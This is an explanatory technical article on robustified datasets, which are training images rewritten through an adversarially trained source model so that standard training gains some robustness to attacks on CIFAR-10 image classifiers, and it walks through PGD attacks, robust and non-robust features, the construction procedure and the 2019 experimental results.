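# Robustified datasets: training sets that give standard training some adversarial robustness

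## Background: adversarial examples, robust training and robust accuracy

A robustified dataset is a set of training images that researchers have altered to keep, as far as possible, only the visual patterns an attack-resistant classifier relies on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary training on such images produces a classifier that withstands some of the attacks that defeat other ordinarily trained classifiers. The most resistant image classifiers get their resistance from a change to the training procedure that takes more computation, whereas this approach changes the training data. Researchers have since argued about how much of the reported resistance is real and where it comes from.

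Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, cat, horse and truck. A network with ordinary training might correctly label a photograph of a horse from the test set. An attacker who knows the network's weights can then create an adversarial example by computing a faint pattern of brightness changes and adding it to the photograph. People still see the same horse, but the network now assigns the altered picture to another class, perhaps "truck".

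The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a fixed set of attacks. An ordinarily trained network listed there correctly classifies 94.78% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 0.0% after the attacker has altered them.

### How much an attacker may change

Defining "faint" precisely requires a number. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, for 3,072 values in all. Each value runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. The list of changes the attacker makes to these values is called δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest size δ may have, and researchers measure that size in two main ways.

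The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A limit of ε = 0.5 in this norm restricts the total change, and the attacker can choose how to distribute it. Spread evenly over the image, the change is only about 2.3 steps per value. The attacker could instead change about 250 values by 8 steps each, or a single value by 127 steps.

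Neither budget contains the other. The ℓ∞ budget forbids that last change, while moving every value by 8 steps gives a δ with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. This makes the ℓ∞ budget much harsher in practice. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the RobustBench results under each budget and found that the listed models correctly classify an average of 76.36% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 0.5 and 53.44% at ℓ∞ 8/255. The two averages cover different models, but the gap is in the expected direction. A robustness figure therefore means very little unless its norm and ε are also reported.

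Both budgets are meant to allow only changes that people would not notice or would not care about, but they sometimes allow larger ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) show a CIFAR-10 image of a horse that people no longer agreed was a horse after an attack altered it within the 8/255 limit. This example is not typical. The attack was on their most robust network, and they estimate from a small study with human participants that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their labels.

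### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training fits a network to the examples as given. Let θ stand for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its label, and L for the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Standard training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over image–label pairs drawn from the data distribution D:

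$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

In practice the average runs over the training set. No attacker appears anywhere in the formula, and this is the gap that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to close. They put the attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

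For each image, the inner maximization finds the allowed change that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these altered images. Training a network this way is called adversarial training. If the loss could be brought close to zero, no attack within the budget would succeed.

The trouble is the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a loop that repeats one small step:

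$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 3,072 values would raise the loss, and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then moves any value that is more than ε from the original image, or outside the valid pixel range, back to the nearest allowed value.

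Suppose a red value in the original horse image is 120 (out of 255), the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The value can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the loop starts at a random point in that range, such as 123, and the gradient for this value stays positive, the value rises to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. All the other values are updated at the same time. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection scales down all of δ whenever its length exceeds ε.

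To check how closely PGD approximates the highest loss an attack could reach, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients would rarely do much better than PGD. The result doesn't prove this, and it concerns only the networks they tested.

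Adversarial training takes much more compute than standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration with the usual ten PGD steps takes nine times as much as a standard one. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with standard models of the same or a related architecture and found that this accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points for models trained to be robust at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 3.5 points for those at ℓ2 0.5.

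### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the current record

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

Robust accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their CIFAR-10 network against their own strongest attacks, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is stricter than PGD alone. That difference is only about two points, but it can be far larger for a network with obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that give the attacker no useful direction even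 though adversarial examples exist nearby.

A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues leads the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, with 73.71% robust accuracy. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, names a modified version of this network as the most robust, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists the same figure but ranks the modified network second, because another attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues (AAAI 2025), also reports a figure above the leader's, 74.97%, with a different architecture, along with 86.06% at ℓ2 0.5.

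| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline on RobustBench | standard | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | adversarial | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | adversarial | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | adversarial | 95.76% | 74.97% |

All of the progress in the table comes from adversarial training, with help from bigger networks and large amounts of synthetic data. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) write in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that competitive models across the leaderboard rely on adversarial training. The leaderboard's rules exclude some other defences, such as those that add randomness when the classifier is in use. The highest achievable robust accuracy is probably below 100%, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people also score only about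 90% on the attacked images.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use features to explain why standard training ends at 0.0%. They define a feature as any function f that takes an image and returns a number. It might measure how furry the picture looks, or how strongly it contains some pattern that no person would notice. To keep the definitions simple, they consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and they shift and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

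A feature is useful (ρ-useful, in their notation) if for some ρ > 0

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

In words: on average the feature's sign agrees with the label, and ρ measures how strongly. A feature is robustly useful (γ-robustly useful) if for some γ > 0

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

where Δ(x) is the set of changes the budget allows. Here the attacker looks at each image and pushes the feature as far as possible towards the wrong label, and the feature still points the right way on average. This is a robust feature. A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second even with γ set to zero:

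$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

It predicts the label on untouched images, and under attack it predicts the wrong one.

Two features can be equally useful and yet differ in this respect, as in the following example with made-up numbers. The first feature measures whether the top half of an image is brighter than the bottom half. It is the sum of the values in the top half minus the sum of those in the bottom half, divided by 3,072. Suppose it averages +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. The second feature is the same calculation over the black and white squares of a one-pixel checkerboard, a pattern nobody would see in a photograph. Suppose it averages +0.005 and −0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

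After rescaling to variance 1, both features have ρ ≈ 0.45. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can shift either sum by up to 0.031 by raising every value that counts positively and lowering every value that counts negatively, or the reverse (ignoring pixels already near black or white). This shift is small compared with the first feature's natural variation, and it lowers the average agreement with the label from 0.45 to about 0.31. For the second feature, the checkerboard, the shift is several times the natural variation, and the average drops to about −2.4, so the feature now points strongly to the wrong class.

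Standard training cannot distinguish the top-half feature from the checkerboard. Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features whose sign is the prediction. In the simplest loss they consider, a feature counts only through its average agreement with the label, so these two count equally. They count differently under the adversarial loss, because an attacker can alter the checkerboard to push any network that relies on it toward the wrong label.

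The definition of a useful, non-robust feature covers some features whose non-robust part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues, citing Gabriel Goh, acknowledge that adding a useful robust feature to a useless non-robust one can produce such a feature. They argue that their experiments rule out these constructions as an explanation of their results. They also allow that adversarial examples can have other causes, and mention some, built by Preetum Nakkiran, that do not exploit non-robust features.

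If standard training picks up any feature that predicts the label, changing the training data alone might make the resulting network robust. A feature's usefulness is an average over a dataset, so it depends on the data as well as the feature. If someone edited the training images so that the checkerboard no longer predicted the label, a network would gain nothing by using it, even without an attacker during training. However, the features in real photographs are not already identified, and removing the fragile ones might not remove every weakness.

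## How a robustified dataset is built

Nobody has a list of the fragile features in real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues use an adversarially trained network as a filter. That network classifies many images correctly under attack, so the quantities it computes from an image should mostly be robust features. For each training image, they take an unrelated picture and alter it until the network computes nearly the same quantities from both. The altered picture then replaces the original image in the training set. Ideally, the only features in it that predict the label are the ones the network uses.

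### The procedure

The adversarially trained network is the source model. Like most image classifiers, it has many layers that turn the pixels into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer that scores each class with a weighted sum of those numbers. This list is the representation layer, and g is the map from an image to the list. Ilyas and colleagues use a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network in which g turns the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 2,048 numbers. Each of these numbers is a function of the image, so each is a feature in the sense defined above.

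The construction goes as follows:

1. Train the source model adversarially on the original training set, then freeze its weights.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and draw a starting image x₀ at random from the training set without regard to y.
3. Beginning at z = x₀, search for an image z that makes ‖g(z) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.
4. Store the result, x_r, with the label y.
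5. Do the same for every other training image, then train a new network on the stored pairs with standard training.

The search in step 3 is gradient descent on the pixels, and it repeats this update:

$$z^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(z^{t} - \alpha\,\frac{v^t}{\|v^t\|_2}\right), \qquad v^t = \nabla_z \|g(z^t)-g(x)\|_2$$

As in a PGD attack under an ℓ2 budget, every step has the same length and clipping keeps the pixel values valid, but here the steps go against the gradient v to reduce the mismatch.

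Suppose x is a photograph of a horse and x₀ is a photograph of a truck. At first, the source model's 2,048 numbers for z are those of the truck. Each step changes z slightly to bring its numbers closer to those of the horse, and the final z goes into the new training set with the label "horse".

Unlike an attack, the search does not limit how far z can move within the space of valid images. With the published step size of 0.1, a single step changes each value by less than half of one of the 255 brightness levels if the change is spread evenly. But a thousand steps can cover a distance of 100, and an all-black image is only about 55 away from an all-white one, so the search has room to change the picture completely.

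### Published settings and cost

Ilyas and colleagues built datasets from two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet that groups the original classes into nine broad classes of animals. The groups vary in size, with "dog" covering 118 of the original classes and "cat" covering five. They used the subset because robust models for the full ImageNet are hard to train and take a lot of computation.

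| Setting | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Budget in adversarial training (ℓ2) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 3 |
| PGD in adversarial training | 7 steps of size ε/5 | 7 steps of size ε/5 |
| Search from a training image | 1,000 steps of size 0.1 | 2,000 steps of size 1 |

They also built a version of CIFAR-10 by starting every search from random Gaussian noise instead of a photograph, which took 10,000 steps per image.

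Building a robustified dataset takes roughly as much computation as adversarially training a second network of the same size as the source model, which must itself be adversarially trained first. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 1,000 steps for each come to 50 million gradient computations. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps needs eight gradient computations per image (seven for the attack and one for the weights), so it reaches 50 million after 125 passes through the training set. Starting from noise multiplies the computation for the search by ten.

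Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, report that the search took about six hours on a single graphics processor, with a smaller ResNet-18 as the source model. They kept the 1,000 steps of size 0.1 but trained their source models at ε = 1.0, twice the original value, so their datasets resemble the 2019 one but do not reproduce it exactly. This much computation is worthwhile only if many new networks train on the same images. Ilyas and colleagues have published their CIFAR-10 datasets, so other researchers can skip the computation.

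### The ideal condition

Ilyas and colleagues state what a perfect robustified dataset would satisfy. Let D be the original data distribution, D_R the robustified one, and F_C the set of features that the source model C uses, which here means the activations in its representation layer. For every feature f,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}[\,f(x)\cdot y\,] = \begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}[\,f(x)\cdot y\,] & \text{if } f\in F_C\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

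Each feature the source model uses should predict the label exactly as well as it did in the original dataset, and no other feature should predict it.

The search approximately enforces the upper line. If g(x_r) equals g(x), all 2,048 activations are the same for the new image as for the old one. The label is also the same, so their average agreement with the label cannot change. This is more than the condition requires, because the search matches the features image by image, not only on average. In practice some mismatch remains, so the upper line holds only as closely as the activations match.

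The lower line is not guaranteed to hold. Ilyas and colleagues have no access to the features outside F_C, so they cannot set the usefulness of those features to zero. They rely on the choice of starting image instead.

Taken literally, the lower line is also impossible to satisfy. A feature can be any function of the image. Suppose f is an activation that the source model uses and that predicts the label, and h is a function that the source model does not use. The sum f + h is not in F_C either, so the lower line requires both h and f + h to have zero usefulness. But usefulness is an average, so the usefulness of f + h is the usefulness of f plus that of h. If h has zero usefulness, f + h is exactly as useful as f. Any dataset that meets the upper line therefore violates the lower one, which is a reason to read the condition as a goal to approximate, as Ilyas and colleagues do.

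If an attacker can easily shift the pattern h, a network that learns f + h is easier to attack than one that learns f. Yet on the robustified images, f and f + h agree with the label equally well on average. Standard training favors f only slightly, and only because h adds noise to the prediction. So a network trained on these images may be less robust than the source model, even if the dataset contains no purely fragile features.

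### Why the starting image must be independent of the label

If the search for the horse started from the horse photograph itself, the mismatch would be zero from the start and the new dataset would be identical to the old one. Starting from a photograph of a different horse would be little better, because that photograph also contains faint patterns typical of horses, such as the checkerboard in the earlier example. If the search left those patterns unchanged, they would end up under the label "horse" and predict it as well as before.

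A fixed rule that pairs each class with a different one would fail too. If every horse image began as a truck image, leftover truck patterns would predict the label "horse" perfectly, and a network trained on these images could learn to classify real trucks as horses.

Drawing x₀ at random avoids both problems, because the leftovers under each label then come from all ten classes in equal proportion. In the two-class notation, if x₀ is independent of y, then

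$$\mathbb{E}[\,f(x_0)\cdot y\,] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_0)]\cdot\mathbb{E}[y] = 0,$$

since every feature has mean 0 after rescaling. Independence also means that about one starting image in ten belongs to the same class as its target. It may seem sensible to exclude these pairs, but doing so would make horse patterns rarer under "horse" than under any other label, and their absence would become a clue.

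The zero is an average over all possible draws, but a real dataset uses only one draw per image. With 50,000 images, the chance agreement left in any one feature is typically about 1/√50,000, or 0.0045. The checkerboard in the earlier example had a usefulness of about 0.45, which is a hundred times as large.

Noise is also independent of the label, and it has the advantage of containing no objects. But it is further from a natural photograph, and the search takes longer.

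Because x₀ is chosen independently of the label, its features do not predict the label. The network trains on x_r, however, and the same is true of the features of x_r outside F_C only if the search leaves them as they were in x₀. Ilyas and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. It would hold if each feature had its own set of pixels, but real features share pixels, so changing one can easily change another.

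### An illustration with a linear source model

The assumption is easy to examine when g is linear, so that g(x) = Wx for some matrix W. The squared mismatch ½‖Wz − Wx‖² has the gradient WᵀW(z − x), which is always a weighted sum of the rows of W. Every step of the search therefore moves z within the space that those rows span, called the row space. The part of x₀ outside the row space never changes. If the steps are small enough, the part inside moves until Wz = Wx, and the search ends at

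$$x_r = x_0 + P(x - x_0),$$

where P is the projection onto the row space. The same result holds for ordinary linear regression. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, show that when a linear model has more parameters than data points, gradient descent leaves unchanged the part of the initial parameters that has no effect on the fit. Here the pixels take the place of the parameters.

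In an invented dataset, each "image" has just two values, x = (y, 0.2y), where the label y is +1 or −1. The example ignores clipping, so values can be negative. An attacker can change each value by up to 0.3. When y = +1, the first value can fall only to 0.7, so it keeps its sign and is a robust feature. The second can fall from 0.2 to −0.1, so it is a non-robust feature. The starting image is x₀ = (y′, 0.2y′), where its label y′ is independent of y.

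If the source model uses only the robust value, then W = (1, 0). The search replaces the first value and leaves the second alone:

$$x_r = (y,\; 0.2y')$$

The second, fragile value now contains no information about y, so it does not help a network trained on these images to predict y. The two values satisfy both lines of the ideal condition.

Now let the source model give the fragile value a tenth of the weight, so that W = (1, 0.1). Every step of the search has to follow the direction (1, 0.1), which means that any change to the first value drags the second along by a tenth as much. Working out the projection gives

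$$x_r \approx (1.010y - 0.010y',\;\; 0.101y + 0.099y')$$

The label's contribution to the second value was 0.2y in the original data and is now 0.101y, so half of the signal has survived. Other weights give the following results:

| Source model's weight on the fragile value | Label signal left in that value | Share of the original signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 50% |
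| 0.2 | 0.200 | 100% |

Standard training by gradient descent from zero weights would give this model a weight of 0.2, relative to a weight of 1 on the first value. With that weight, the search restores the original image, and the filter removes nothing.

The weight of 0.1 is more worrying because that source model is perfectly robust. Its output is 1.02y, and the attacker can shift it by at most 0.33, which is never enough to change the sign. But the new network is trained only on the images, where the second value still always has the same sign as y. Its size is about 0.2 when y and y′ agree and about 0.002 when they differ. The network could therefore classify the whole training set correctly from this fragile value alone, although with almost no margin for half of the images. The purity of the images depends on the source model's features, which can be impure even when its predictions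 are robust.

If g were linear, 2,048 activations could control at most 2,048 of the 3,072 directions in pixel space, and at least 1,024 would stay exactly as they were in x₀. But a deep network responds to different directions at different images, so the directions the search can change vary as z moves, and over 1,000 steps the search could alter features that a single step would not. Nobody can tell from the formula how much label signal gets through. Vaishnavi and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the rewritten images still contain some non-robust features, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different method.

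### What the images look like

With an adversarially trained source model, the truck in the earlier example turns into a recognisable horse. Ilyas and colleagues describe the new training set as similar in content to the original. For comparison, they also built a non-robust dataset by running the same search with a source model that had standard training. Those images mostly still look like their starting pictures, so a person would see a truck labelled "horse" and think the label was a mistake. Crawford and colleagues repeated both constructions and also found that only the robustified images looked related to their labels.

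When the images are made from noise, the robustified ones again resemble the originals and the non-robust ones do not. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these non-robust images are so unlike real photographs that networks trained on them do badly on the real test set.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the same search in more detail to find out what a network's representation layer records about an image. They trained standard and robust ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet. With the standard network, the search could produce an image that looked almost identical to the starting image yet had nearly the same representation as a completely different target image. With the robust network, the result resembled the target whichever starting image they used, though it was not an exact copy.

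They then limited how far the search could move from the starting image in ℓ2 distance, and measured how close it came to the target's representation. The search came close within a short distance on the standard network, but on the robust network it could not do so until the limit was far larger than the ε used in adversarial training. This is presumably due in part to adversarial training itself, which penalises a network whose output changes a lot when the pixels change a little. Engstrom and colleagues suspect a further reason, that for a robust network two images may have to look alike to people before their representations match. In their pictures, some visible features of the target appear even under a tight limit.

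These findings make the robustified images look convincing, but they also make the assumption about untouched features more doubtful. With a standard source model, the search barely changes the starting picture, so most of x₀ probably remains, but with a robust one it has to change much of the picture. The faint patterns of the truck may well disappear with the truck, and whatever replaces them comes from the gradients of one particular network.

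### How it differs from distillation

The procedure transfers something from one trained network to another, and there is an older and more direct way of doing that. In knowledge distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained one (the teacher). Vaishnavi and colleagues write the usual objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(1-\alpha)\,L_{CE}(S^{t}(x),y) + \alpha\,t^{2}\,L_{KL}(S^{t}(x),T^{t}(x))\big]$$

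Here S is the student, with weights θ, and T is the teacher. L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, and L_KL measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The networks divide their class scores by the temperature t before converting them to probabilities. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, so the student can also learn from the smaller ones, such as the probability of "deer" that the teacher gives an image of a horse. α sets the balance between matching the teacher and fitting the labels, and at α = 1 the labels have no effect on the loss.

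Knowledge distillation keeps the original images but changes the loss, and the teacher has to process every image the student trains on. Training on a robustified dataset uses the ordinary loss and labels, and the source model is not needed once the images are finished. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their experiment is a form of distillation in a broad sense, and that distillation might transfer robustness too. They wanted to change only the training set because a robust network would then show that vulnerability depends on the data.

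Vaishnavi and colleagues propose a method that falls between the two. Their student trains on the original photographs with the loss

$$\lambda\,L_{CE}(S(x),y) + L_R\big(g_S(x),\,g_T(x)\big),$$

where L_R measures the distance between the representation layers of the student and the teacher. They match representations because the outputs of an accurate teacher are close to the correct labels and so add little to them. The comparison with Ilyas and colleagues is a neat one. Both methods bring two representations together. Ilyas and colleagues hold one network fixed and adjust the pixels of an image, while Vaishnavi and colleagues hold the image fixed and adjust the weights of a second network. Only the second approach puts the robust representation into the student directly. A student that trains on robustified images is free to build some other representation that happens to fit them.

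Dataset distillation has a different purpose. Tongzhou Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to replace a large training set with a very small one that produces much the same classifier. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it chooses pixels so that training on them leads to particular weights, and the resulting images do not look like natural photographs. A robustified dataset has one image for every original and is built to match activations, without reference to the weights of the network that will be trained on it. Other researchers have since optimised training images for robustness directly, without a robust source model.

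The researcher Eric Wallace compared related experiments by Ilyas and his co-authors, which used mislabelled images, to distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the narrower term "feature distillation", meaning that the new network comes to use the same features as the source model, and said they believe this is exactly what happens. They ruled out the possibility that the new network copies the source model's weights, because the experiments also work when the two have different architectures.

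## The 2019 experiment and its non-robust control

Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on the rewritten CIFAR-10 images with standard training and tested them on the unmodified test set. They attacked every network at ℓ2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5. The source model's adversarial training also used a budget of 0.5. The first two rows of the table show the two source models, which were trained on the original photographs. The other four networks all had standard training.

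| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ2 0.25) | Robust accuracy (ℓ2 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified dataset, started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robustified dataset, started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Non-robust dataset, started from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
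| Non-robust dataset, started from noise | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

Under attack at the smaller budget, the standard network trained on the original photographs correctly classifies 449 of the 10,000 test images. The network trained on the robustified dataset started from images correctly classifies 4,820. Neither network was trained on adversarial examples.

At the larger budget of 0.5, the new network's accuracy of 21.85% is only about twice that of a program that always answers "horse". The ten classes are equally common, so that program would be right 10% of the time, and no attack could lower this because the program ignores the picture. At 0.25, the new network does nearly five times as well as the program.

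The network trained on the robustified dataset is also worse than its source model in every column. Of the images it classifies correctly without an attack, it still classifies 56% correctly under the smaller attack budget and 26% under the larger one, compared with 91% and 78% for the source model. Building a robustified dataset requires already having the more accurate and more robust source model, so the result matters mainly as evidence about where robustness comes from.

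The two robustified datasets give nearly the same result at 0.25, but at 0.5 the version started from noise is ahead by 7.55 points. It is not clear why. Noise has no leftover patterns from real photographs, which might help, but the search from noise also ran for ten times as many steps. The table gives a single figure for each network, with no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

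Ilyas and colleagues ran the same comparison on Restricted ImageNet. They published those accuracies only as a chart, so later researchers have exact figures to check against only for CIFAR-10.

### Why the non-robust dataset is the right control

Rewriting 50,000 photographs mixes each one with traces of an unrelated picture, destroys information, and lowers the accuracy of the resulting network. Any of these effects might make a network harder to attack. For example, researchers often distort training images to stop a network from relying on small details.

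The non-robust dataset tests this possibility. It uses the same photographs, labels, method of drawing starting images, and search. Ilyas and colleagues tried several learning rates and batch sizes for each dataset and ended up with identical training settings for the robustified and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. They changed only the source model, which had standard training instead of adversarial training.

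Rewriting the images is not enough to produce robustness, because the control network was also trained on rewritten images and has almost none. Its accuracy under attack is 0.82% at the smaller budget of 0.25 and 0.0% at the larger one. At the smaller budget, it does even worse than the network trained on untouched photographs.

The control network has a clean accuracy of 87.68%, slightly higher than that of the network trained on the robustified dataset, and it does worse only under attack. Its failure under attack therefore can't be explained by a failure to learn ordinary classification.

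That accuracy is surprising because most of these images still look like their random starting pictures, and a visible truck doesn't help predict the label "horse". The network must have learned from faint patterns that the search added to the truck picture. Real horse photographs must contain similar patterns, or the network could not recognise real horses.

The version started from noise is a weaker control, because its network reaches only 45.60% accuracy on ordinary images. Its accuracy is probably low because its training images look nothing like real photographs. With a standard source model, a small change to the noise can be enough to match a photograph's representation. The robustified images started from noise do resemble the originals, and the network trained on them reaches 84.10%.

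Having robust features in the training set is not enough to make a network robust. The original photographs contain visible shapes that match their labels, yet standard training on them gives only 4.49% robust accuracy. The presence of such shapes in the robustified images, and their absence from the non-robust ones, therefore can't by itself explain why the robustified dataset works.

Ilyas and colleagues' preferred explanation fits all three results. The original photographs contain both robust and fragile patterns, and standard training picks up both. The network does best under attack when trained on the robustified dataset, which contains mainly robust patterns, and worst when trained on the non-robust dataset, which contains mainly fragile ones.

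### Checks on the attack and the architecture

Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so a weak attack could have produced the 48%. To test for this, Ilyas and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps until the accuracy stopped falling, going up to 2,500. The attack they used in adversarial training had seven steps. They also searched over step sizes.

They then changed the quantity that the attack tries to raise. PGD normally raises the classification loss, which depends on the probability that the network gives the correct class. When a network is extremely confident, that probability is so close to 1 that the loss barely responds to small changes in the image, and rounding errors can spoil the gradient. A loss function by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner avoids this by using the class scores Z, before the network converts them to probabilities.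 In its basic form, the attacker tries to lower

$$Z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i(x+\delta),$$

which is the lead of the correct class y over its closest rival. Once the lead drops below zero, the network gives the wrong answer. The gradient of this lead does not fade merely because the network is confident.

With 1,000 steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss, accuracy settled at 48.27%, the same value as with PGD. No combination of attack and step size lowered it by more than two percentage points. (In the main results, 48.27% belongs to the dataset started from noise and 48.20% to the one started from images, a difference too small to matter here.)

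These checks make it unlikely that the attack simply stopped too early. They are less useful against obfuscated gradients, because both attacks follow the gradient, and extra steps don't help if the gradient points in a useless direction. The plateau result also covers only the smaller ℓ2 budget. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) later applied AutoAttack to networks trained on a similar dataset and got much less favourable results.

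Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks with other architectures, to check that the new network does not simply copy the source model's weights. They report that the results held for both the robustified and the non-robust dataset, but they give no figures and do not name the architectures.

*Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a method that adds images from a second dataset to adversarial training, and uses robustified datasets to check whether the method teaches a network better features. The networks trained on these datasets had a different architecture, a 34-layer WideResNet, which has many more channels per layer than an ordinary ResNet. When the source model came from conventional adversarial training, these networks reached a clean accuracy of 87.49% and a robust accuracy of 30.79%, averaged over five runs.

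The second figure, 30.79%, was measured with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. PGD repeats such steps, recomputing the gradient each time, and usually finds adversarial examples that FGSM misses, so the figure is only a loose upper limit on robust accuracy. The attack also uses the ℓ∞ norm, so the figure is not comparable with those from 2019. The experiment has no non-robust control, but it does confirm that a quite different network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from robustified images, with a clean accuracy close to the original 85.40%.

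When the source model came from the new method, clean accuracy rose to 88.19% and robust accuracy to 31.82%. The gain in clean accuracy is several times the variation between runs, but the gain in robust accuracy is about one point, roughly the same as the variation between runs, so it could be chance. If robustified datasets reliably passed on their source model's robustness, a better source should produce a clearly more robust network. This experiment is too small, and its attack too weak, to show whether that happens.

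### Where the rest of the robustness goes

At the smaller attack budget, the network trained on robustified images reaches about 48% accuracy, compared with 82.48% for its source model. To find out why the gap is so large, Ilyas and colleagues also made a robustified test set by running the search on the test images. They then attacked the new network at ε = 0.25 on three sets of images.

| Images under attack | Robust accuracy |
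|---|---|
| Robustified training set | 77.33% |
| Robustified test set | 62.49% |
| Ordinary test set | 48.27% |

The network scores 14.84 points lower on the robustified test set than on the robustified training set. The same search produced both sets, but the network was not trained on the test images. Most networks do better on examples they were trained on than on new ones, and this applies to robust accuracy too.

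The network loses another 14.22 points between the robustified test set and the ordinary one. Both sets contain images it has not seen, but the ordinary images have not gone through the search. Ilyas and colleagues call this distributional shift, meaning that the network was trained on one kind of image and is tested on another. The two losses are almost equal and total 29 points.

A shift of this kind could easily reduce robustness. Real photographs contain fragile patterns that the search had scrambled in the training set. Training on that set would not teach the network what those patterns mean, but it would also do little to make the network insensitive to them. If the network happens to respond to one of them, an attacker can exploit that response, even if the pattern predicts nothing.

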